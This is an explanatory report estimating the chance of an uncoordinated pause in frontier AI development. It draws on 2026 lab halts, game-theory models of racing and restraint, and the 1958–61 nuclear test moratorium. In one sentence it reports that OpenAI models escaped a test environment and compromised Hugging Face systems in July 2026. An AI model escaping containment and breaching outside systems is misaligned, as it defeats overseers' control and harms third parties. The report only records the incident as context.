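# How likely is a pause in frontier AI development without deliberate coordination?

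## What counts as a pause, and what counts as coordination

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Since 2023 many researchers, and lately some of the companies' own chief executives, have argued that it should go more slowly because the people who build these systems cannot yet be sure of controlling them. Most proposals rely on an agreement between companies, a law, or a treaty between states. The question here is how likely frontier development is to pause or slow if nobody arranges a joint halt.

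The answer depends heavily on what counts as a pause. If any stop at any company counts, one has already happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had halted part of its training for two weeks on its own initiative. If only a halt of six months or more at every leading company counts, there is no example yet.

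### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) covered the letter a week later, and the count has since passed 31,000.

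The Future of Life Institute called for a narrower pause than many people thought. It explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. The pause was meant for a very small pool of developers, and the institute suggested that "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean a training run above some threshold of computation.

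No major developer stopped. Six months later, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) told Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that there had obviously been no pause. Tegmark answered that he had never expected an immediate one and had mainly wanted to make the subject respectable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also complained, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". On a literal reading of the letter, OpenAI could have claimed to be doing roughly what the signatories wanted, but it had not halted anything. It was between two large training runs, and by Altman's account in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) it was doing other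 work on top of GPT-4, some of which raised safety issues of its own. By June, well within the six months the letter had proposed, Google DeepMind was developing its Gemini model, as The Decoder (2023) noted in an update.

From outside, a routine gap between training runs can look like a pause. This uncertainty arose again in November 2026, when Anthropic said that it had put off training its next model. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of training and would now use the same computing power for the next step of its normal cycle. Another commenter separately pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, a sacrifice that is harder to explain as routine.

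### The stages a pause can stop

Altman's complaint about nuance had a factual basis. Developers build a frontier model in several stages, and they can stop one stage while the others continue.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones as the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or coding problems. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their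 specifications. They then combine it with other components, such as a chat interface and content filters, and use it inside the company or release it to customers.

Internal use matters because a company can use an unreleased model for the research that produces the next one. For that reason, Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for such research, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

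Developers stopped several of these stages separately in 2026. OpenAI suspended internal access to one model and restored it, within limits, after adding safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August the company announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and that it was still holding back its largest run while smaller-scale training continued. Anthropic's delay applied to pre-training, while smaller internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

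How much a pause achieves depends on which stage of development it covers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use, and less from model size alone. A rule aimed only at ever-larger pre-training runs, which is close to what the 2023 signatories had in mind, would therefore cover a smaller share of progress today than in 2023.

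Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defined a pause more broadly. They wanted a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model to suspend further training of that model and similar ones, their deployment, access to similar models already in use, and publication of related research. They were less certain about stopping the research itself. They also relayed advice that developers plan in advance which other projects will use the freed computing capacity. A company could therefore pause a model and still keep all its chips in use.

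### Three outcomes

In a single-developer pause, one company stops a defined part of its frontier work while its rivals continue. The halts of 2026 were pauses of this kind, and most lasted only weeks.

A long frontier-wide pause is a stop of six months or more by every developer at or near the frontier. Six months was the minimum in the 2023 letter, and it is also a sensible threshold given the gaps between developers. StanislavKrym quotes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped alone for six months would probably lose its place at the frontier. If every American company stopped for a year, Chinese developers could catch up and keep advancing the frontier, so a frontier-wide pause has to include them. The Future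 of Life Institute said in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up, but that claim is much harder to defend if the gaps are as small as Amodei describes.

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which the best systems improve, whether or not anyone stops work. It could happen with every laboratory working as hard as it could, if each further gain took more resources than the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress, and stagnation would be a slowdown even if no company had chosen it. A pause by a single developer may cause no slowdown, because its rivals keep going and it may make up part of the lost time through smaller experiments.

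Public statements blur these distinctions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announces that Anthropic has delayed its next pre-training run. These positions are consistent because Amodei rejects a general halt and reports a partial one at his own company. The companies have settled on the word "pacing". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took this to mean that laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, with no fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Pacing of that kind counts as a pause only if it stops an identifiable piece of work. Otherwise it counts as a slowdown, but only if the rate of improvement falls.

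### How work could stop without coordination

The simplest route to a pause is for one developer to decide on its own to stop. A company may do this because it finds something alarming in a model or because its own policy requires it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's internal policy had committed it to pausing development once a model reached a certain level of danger.

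Several developers might also hold back without an agreement, each because it expects the others to. This report calls that tacit restraint. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought he saw something like it in August 2026. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the leading laboratories to racing drivers under a caution flag, except that no formal agreement obliged any of them to slow down. It also listed less flattering explanations. Companies about to sell shares to the public might want to rein in their spending, or they might have run out of computing capacity. Tacit restraint is difficult to establish because it depends on what each company expects of the others, and an observer sees only that several of them have slowed at once.

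Governments can slow frontier work while pursuing some other aim. A court might restrict the use of copyrighted text as training data, or a regulator might limit how much electricity new data centres can draw from the grid. Such measures would affect pre-training most, since it needs the most data and computing power. Governments might also intervene to protect consumers. In the week of the 2023 letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, according to the Future of Life Institute.

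A shortage of chips, power or money could also slow every developer at about the same time, which a decision at one company cannot do. Very few companies make the chips that frontier training requires, the data centres use electricity on an industrial scale, and investors have to keep paying for both. An outside shock could affect developers just as widely. A war that cut off the supply of chips would stop work that nobody wanted to stop, and a financial crash might do the same.

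### Where coordination begins

Deliberate coordination means an agreement between developers or states, or a law binding all developers in a country, made in order to slow frontier AI. A grid rule or court case that slows frontier AI only as a side effect does not count, even if it has a larger effect than such an agreement or law.

Purpose is a better test of coordination than effect, or than whether a government acted, because it suits readers deciding whether to campaign for a pause. They want to know what will happen if the campaign fails or never starts. A law against fast AI development is what the campaign would be trying to win, so it can't be part of that baseline. A copyright ruling can be, because it would come with or without the campaign. The test is harder to apply when motives are mixed. Legislators who restrict data centres, for example, may be thinking of both household electricity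 bills and AI, in which case the law's stated purpose is the best evidence available.

By this test, the legislation Amodei proposes, which includes speed limits on using AI to improve AI, would be coordination, but his company's voluntary waiting period is not. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of what they call coordinated pausing, and this report counts only three of them as coordination. In the mildest version, each developer stops voluntarily and only public pressure enforces the pause. That version is uncoordinated because the developers have not agreed to anything. The others rest on an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose findings bind all its clients, or a legal duty, so they count as deliberate coordination.

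Some cases are close to the line between coordinated and uncoordinated pauses. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose three other developers had each suspended similar training after reading the news. These would be three single-developer pauses that happened to overlap if each developer acted on its own view of its own risks, or tacit restraint if each held back because it counted on the others to do the same. Neither is coordination, but if the three had then agreed on a common date for restarting, the pause would have been coordinated from that point on.

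Government vetting is harder to classify. In the summer of 2026, the White House was working on a plan to examine frontier models before their wide release, a process Axios described as voluntary. Such a review falls outside the definition because its purpose is to find dangerous flaws, and any delay is a side effect. A binding rule that set a minimum interval between model generations would fall within the definition, although companies might experience the two in much the same way.

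### Outcome, length and date

To estimate the probability of a pause, a forecaster must first specify the outcome, its minimum length, and the date by which it must start. For example, a forecaster could assign a probability to "every developer at or near the frontier stops training its most capable models for at least six months, starting before 2030". If "every developer" were changed to "any developer" and "six months" to "two weeks", the statement would describe something that has already happened.

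The date has a large effect too. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a long frontier-wide pause were 3% each year, independent of earlier years. The chance of at least one within *n* years would be 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or 14% over five years and 26% over ten. Two forecasters who agree on the yearly chance could therefore publish very different figures if they chose different dates. The probability also depends on whether the pause has to begin or finish by the date. A six-month pause that must finish by the end of 2027 has to begin by the start of July that year.

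The default probability is the probability of a given pause or slowdown by a given date if there is no deliberate coordination. Forecasting questions often leave out that condition, and their answers then blend two quantities. Writing C for coordination:

P(pause) = P(C) × P(pause | C) + P(no C) × P(pause | no C)

Only the last factor is the default probability. Take a forecaster who gives a long pause a 10% chance overall, thinks coordination 15% likely, and expects it to produce such a pause half the time. Coordination then accounts for 7.5 of the 10 percentage points. The remaining 2.5 points are spread over the 85% of cases without coordination, which makes the default probability about 3%, less than a third of the headline figure. (These numbers too are invented.)

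Setting aside every future with coordination also removes many of the futures with the worst warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming events that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. A warning shot would make companies more likely to stop on their own, but it would also make agreements and laws more likely. The remaining futures are calmer on average, so companies in them have less reason to stop.

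## What game theory says about rivals who could stop

Tacit restraint depends on what each developer expects to gain or lose by continuing when its rivals stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, analyzes such situations mainly by looking for equilibria. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Self-interested rivals can sustain a pause that nobody arranged only if it is an equilibrium, because no contract or law holds them to it.

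### One choice, two games

Suppose that two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10 units, and that each must either race or pause. If they make the same choice, each earns 5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer takes all 10. Racing by either developer, or by both, also exposes each of them to an expected loss *d*: the probability of losing control of an AI system, multiplied by the harm this would do them. (The numbers are invented.)

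With *d* = 2, the payoffs are as follows, A's first and B's second.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 3, 3 |

If B pauses, A gets 8 by racing and only 5 by pausing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and −2 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that was sure its rival would pause would still do better by racing.

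Now raise *d* to 7 and leave everything else alone.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −7, 3 |
| A races | 3, −7 | −2, −2 |

A now does better to pause if B pauses (5 against 3), but still does better to race if B races (−2 against −7). Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. Company heads who say they would stop together but can't stop alone are describing this second game.

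One game changes into the other at *d* = 5, the amount a developer gains by taking the whole market instead of half. Once the expected loss from losing control exceeds that gain, a developer whose rival has stopped does better to stop too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation with the same turning point, where mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first.

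A also needs some confidence that B will pause. If A puts the probability of that at *p*, pausing is worth 5*p* − *d*(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 5*p* + 5 − *d*, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than 5/*d*. That threshold is about 71% when *d* = 7 and 25% when *d* = 20.

The right-hand column of the tables, where B races, supports the opposite conclusion. A suffers the loss *d* whatever it does, so *d* drops out of A's comparison and A races however great the danger. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and builds a much more pessimistic model on it, in which the race is already under way, each player takes its opponent's acceleration as given, and second place is worth almost nothing. In that model, a larger catastrophe deters nobody and only widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system at an expected loss. Tan concludes that warning shots will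 not deter them either.

That conclusion assumes that each player is certain its rivals will carry on, and that a second racer adds no danger. If A had real doubt about whether B would carry on, a warning shot that raised *d* from 7 to 20 would cut the confidence A needs that B will stop, from 71% to 25%. And if A's racing added more than 5 units of expected loss on top of B's, A would do better to stop even if B carried on.

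### How much safety rivals give up

Besides the two choices in the tables, a developer can carry on with fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

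A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The mechanism is easiest to follow when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then picks the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by ε/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

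More teams make this worse because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less from its own recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out two cases with more information. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
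| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information raises the danger in every row. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

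Nobody in this model can stop. Some team finishes the AI even if every team takes full precautions, so the percentages are about how carefully rivals race. The top left cell is still of some interest because it shows two teams with moderate enmity both choosing full precautions without any agreement. Adding three more teams, or giving the teams a little knowledge of their own strength, is enough to change that result.

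### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapted this model to two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. By superintelligence they mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure they based on surveys of experts, and pausing carries none. The result depends on four variables:

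- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0 to 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) falls on both states. A safe win counts as 1, so *C* = 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how reliably the stronger state wins. Near zero, the slightest lead is decisive.

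Let *L* be a state's probability of losing if both states make the same choice. It does best to pause beside a rival that also pauses when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and it does best to pause even against a rival that races when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

For two equally capable states, *L* is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds for *C*.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
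|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a race is the only equilibrium below 1.6 (Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game (Trust). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). A smaller prize or a less predictable contest lowers both thresholds.

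A lead gives the two states different thresholds for pausing. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time (Δ = 0.2 with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1). It will pause even against a racing laggard once *C* reaches about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. But the laggard will not join a pause until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops and the laggard speeds up, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

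The thresholds look low for an outcome that might include human extinction. If leaders accepted the 15% figure and thought a catastrophe even twice as bad as victory is good, equal states would already be in the assurance game. However, a state that "pauses" here still has some chance of winning the race with a safe superintelligence, so it is really developing more slowly and with full precautions. If a pausing state could no longer win, the second threshold would be infinite, and a lone pause would never be worthwhile, however bad a catastrophe would be.

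Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see the cost, *C*, as high. They cite the 2023 open letter, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the network of government safety institutes founded since. Two of the seven researchers hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The evidence is suggestive, but it concerns only *C*. Pausing becomes rational when *C* is large relative to *W*, and the perceived value of winning may have risen as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which puts *W* close to its maximum.

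### Two firms that can change speed

In both of these models the players choose only once, whereas real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm racing at full speed.

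There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. Each firm cares only about its own profit, which, before any disaster, rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for a Markov perfect equilibrium. A Markov strategy is a rule that sets a firm's speed based only on the current state (the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold), regardless of how they got there. A pair of these rules is a Markov perfect equilibrium if neither firm could do better with a different rule from any starting position, including positions neither expects to reach. This last requirement excludes empty threats, because a firm must want to follow its rule when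 the time comes.

Suppose that a racing firm's progress raises its own profit by 20% a year and an equally fast rival's progress lowers it by 10% a year. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at 30% a year, safety advances at half of racing speed, and the annual hazard of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. These figures are illustrative, but the formulas are Fudenberg and Koh's. If the hazard is below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and staying permanently at the pace of safety is not. Between 5% and 10%, both are equilibria. Above 10%, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain from slowing to the safe pace even briefly. The strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing is still an equilibrium.

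Faster safety research favours restraint because firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. If safety advanced at 80% of racing speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4% a year. Patience generally helps too, because the worst dangers of a race come later. But neither guarantees restraint. When the hazard rises in proportion to how far firms are ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

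Under pacing, two tied firms race while they are below the safety threshold. Once they reach it, they advance at exactly the speed the threshold moves. If they are slightly above it, both stop until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race.

The last part holds because the systems the firms have already built stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If the wait is short, the firms give up a little growth and face a little danger before reaching a safe future. A long wait would mean years of flat profits with a fair chance of disaster before the safe period begins, and the firms would rather spend those years growing. In the example above, with a hazard of 9% a year, tied firms pause if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up and race if it needs longer. At 15% a year, the limit is about 27 months. A warning can therefore stop both firms if it comes when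 the frontier is only a little too far ahead of safety, but the same warning two or three years later stops neither.

In this model, a long but temporary frontier-wide pause can happen without any agreement. Once safety has caught up, both firms resume development at the slower pace that safety research allows.

The firms must still get to that equilibrium, and at present developers are racing. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader slows to the safe pace until its rival draws level. If the rival keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing and ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. The leader therefore has no reason to try this against a rival that it knows will always race. But it loses only about 1.5%, because it can go back to racing. If the rival did join it at the safe pace after catching up, the leader would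 get about 0.37. So a leader who saw even an 18% chance of this would do better to slow down, far less than the 71% confidence needed in the second payoff table.

### Whether rivals can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can keep to the pace of safety without an agreement if each follows a simple rule: hold the pace while the other does, and race forever once it breaks away. Unless the hazard is so high that the threat to race is empty, the rule works exactly when both firms do better by pacing than by both racing. Restraint of this kind depends on each firm noticing what the other does, because the threat deters a firm only if it expects to be found out in time. States can make harsher threats, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres.

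AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new model becomes visible, earns profits or creates risk, which lets a cheating firm build up a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a hazard of 6% a year, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than about ten months. At 9% it would survive a lag of about six years, because a head start is worth much less when disaster is likely to cut it short. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

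Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies two firms that cannot restart after stopping, and assumes that each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even in cases where no such equilibrium would exist if each firm saw the other stop immediately. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, although each would prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

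In an extended version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops. When the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria, and faster detection can make matters worse at first because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. At high levels of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

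This is compatible with the 2013 result that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how close the contest is and then make a single choice, so the knowledge can only tempt them to take more risk. The firms in the later model learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond. An outside evaluator who reported on unreleased models would provide both kinds of information, and the stronger effect would depend on whether developers could still change their plans.

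### More players, and players who disagree

Several companies work at or near the frontier, and extra players usually make restraint harder. Suppose A faces five rivals in the second payoff table, with *d* = 7, and any one of them can create the danger by racing. If A still gains 5 by racing, whatever the others do, it must be 71% sure that all five will pause. If their decisions are independent, A must be about 93% sure that each one will pause. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model by the concentration of computing power and talent, but they also expect that more players would leave less room for a rational pause.

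Having many firms does not by itself rule out an uncoordinated pause. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that the reasoning that leads two firms to stop extends to any number, if every stop is immediately visible. Each firm knows that whenever a firm stops, those still running will see it, and that the last one running would rather stop than continue alone. The argument requires all the firms to know how great the danger is, and to know that the others know it too.

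In reality, as Rendall and colleagues point out, even developers who are trying to act responsibly will reach different conclusions about what is safe. This exposes them to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome because any one of them can go ahead alone. In the second payoff table, a developer that guessed *d* at 4.9 when it was really 7 would race whatever the others did. Its rivals, seeing this, would do better to race as well, even if they had all judged the danger correctly, so one developer's optimism is enough to turn an assurance game back into a race.

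The curse makes a single-developer pause more likely and a frontier-wide pause less likely. If each of six developers independently has a 30% chance of deciding that the danger justifies stopping, there is an 88% chance that at least one stops and a less than 0.1% chance that all six do. Even if each had a 90% chance of stopping, all six would do so only 53% of the time. A frontier-wide pause requires even the least cautious developer to stop, while a single-developer pause requires only the most cautious one to. One company's willingness to stop is therefore very weak evidence that they all would.

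Two things weaken the argument. First, developers do not decide independently. They read the same incident reports and watch one another, so their decisions to stop tend to coincide, which makes a joint halt more likely than these figures imply. Second, a reckless developer matters only if it can reach the frontier. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable humans at most mental work), several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have trained a frontier model, but a longer pause would give more of them time to catch up.

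Beliefs about a rival's intentions can do as much harm as beliefs about the danger. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they cite research that attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and firms associated with the United States. They also warn that China may feel forced to race if the story is widely believed. In an assurance game, two players who would both rather pause end up racing if each believes that the other will not stop.

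### Why the models give no probability

The conditions these models give are hard to turn into odds, first because nobody has measured the inputs. No one knows the yearly hazard of a disaster at a given distance above "safety", or how a head of state would weigh losing the race against losing civilisation. The results are sensitive to such numbers. In the example with two firms, pacing cannot last if the hazard is 4%, while constant racing cannot last if it is 11%.

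Better measurement would not remove all the uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that game theory identifies which outcomes would be stable but does not predict what the other player will do. Suppose a forecaster puts a 30% chance on conditions in which only racing is stable, 50% on conditions in which racing and restraint are both stable, and 20% on conditions in which only restraint is. The probability of restraint could then be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on what rivals do when both are stable.

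There is some reason to expect the lower part of that range if nobody coordinates. Players in an assurance game usually use treaties, shared inspections and public commitments to convince one another that they will stop, but the default probability excludes most of these by definition. Without them, rivals have to infer each other's intentions from conduct, and so far they have mostly seen racing. A leader could change those expectations by slowing down first, if it can bear the loss.

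## Past technology races, and technologies that stalled without an agreement

Governments and companies have sometimes stopped work on a powerful technology while their rivals were free to continue. Historians usually know how the rivals responded. Some also stopped, but more often they kept going, and at least one sped up. The best-documented cases are races between states over weapons. Commercial technologies have also stalled because of high costs, accidents, regulation or public opposition.

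### The atomic bomb after the German threat had gone

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. But in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale programme because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. The Americans did not learn how little the Germans had done until November 1944, when an intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg.

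The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb, and historians know of only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. They had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, the roughly two billion dollars they had spent, and the prospect of a rivalry with the Soviet Union. Some of the project's scientists objected in the summer of 1945, but mostly to dropping the bomb on cities without warning.

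One competitor dropped out without any agreement, but this had no effect on the leader for more than two years because the leader did not know about it. When the news arrived, it changed very little. A developer that starts racing because of one rival may keep racing after that rival stops. The case is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, though, because American leaders were fighting a war and believed that more soldiers would die if they delayed.

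The United States' lead in nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own bomb in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, rival AI teams would be close behind the leader. He therefore rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leader would have little time to do it.

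### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The closest historical match to a long frontier-wide pause is the period from November 1958 to September 1961, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

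The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on 31 March 1958 that it would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. Only days earlier it had finished its largest series of tests so far, according to a history in the document archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The announcement put political pressure on the American government, whose officials disagreed about whether to respond. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead.

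That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether violations of a test ban could be detected. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to stop US testing for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, 1958). The three governments set the talks for 31 October, and all of them rushed through more tests in the weeks before.

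The moratorium nearly failed at once because the Soviet Union kept testing for several days after the talks opened. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), dated 7 November, that this released the United States from its offer. The moratorium survived because he kept the suspension going anyway, "for the time being", and the Soviet tests stopped. If the United States had followed Fudenberg and Koh's rule for keeping two firms at a safe pace, in which each races forever once the other breaks away, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

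The American commitment ran out on 31 December 1959. Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to test again, but would give notice first. None of the three powers tested for another twenty months, even after France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

Those twenty months are the best example among these cases of tacit restraint between leading rivals, though the restraint was not wholly tacit, because negotiations continued in Geneva and whoever tested first would be blamed for wrecking them. Each government also had a fair chance of detecting a large test by the others. Underground tests were harder to detect, and critics of the moratorium in Washington spent much of this period working out how the Soviet Union might hide them.

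Pressure to resume testing built up on both sides. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave way to his military first, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. His government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and it did so two days later. According to a chronology in the ICAAD archive, President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. The chronology also lists two Soviet tests that October with estimated yields of thirty and fifty megatons. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in the spring of 1962.

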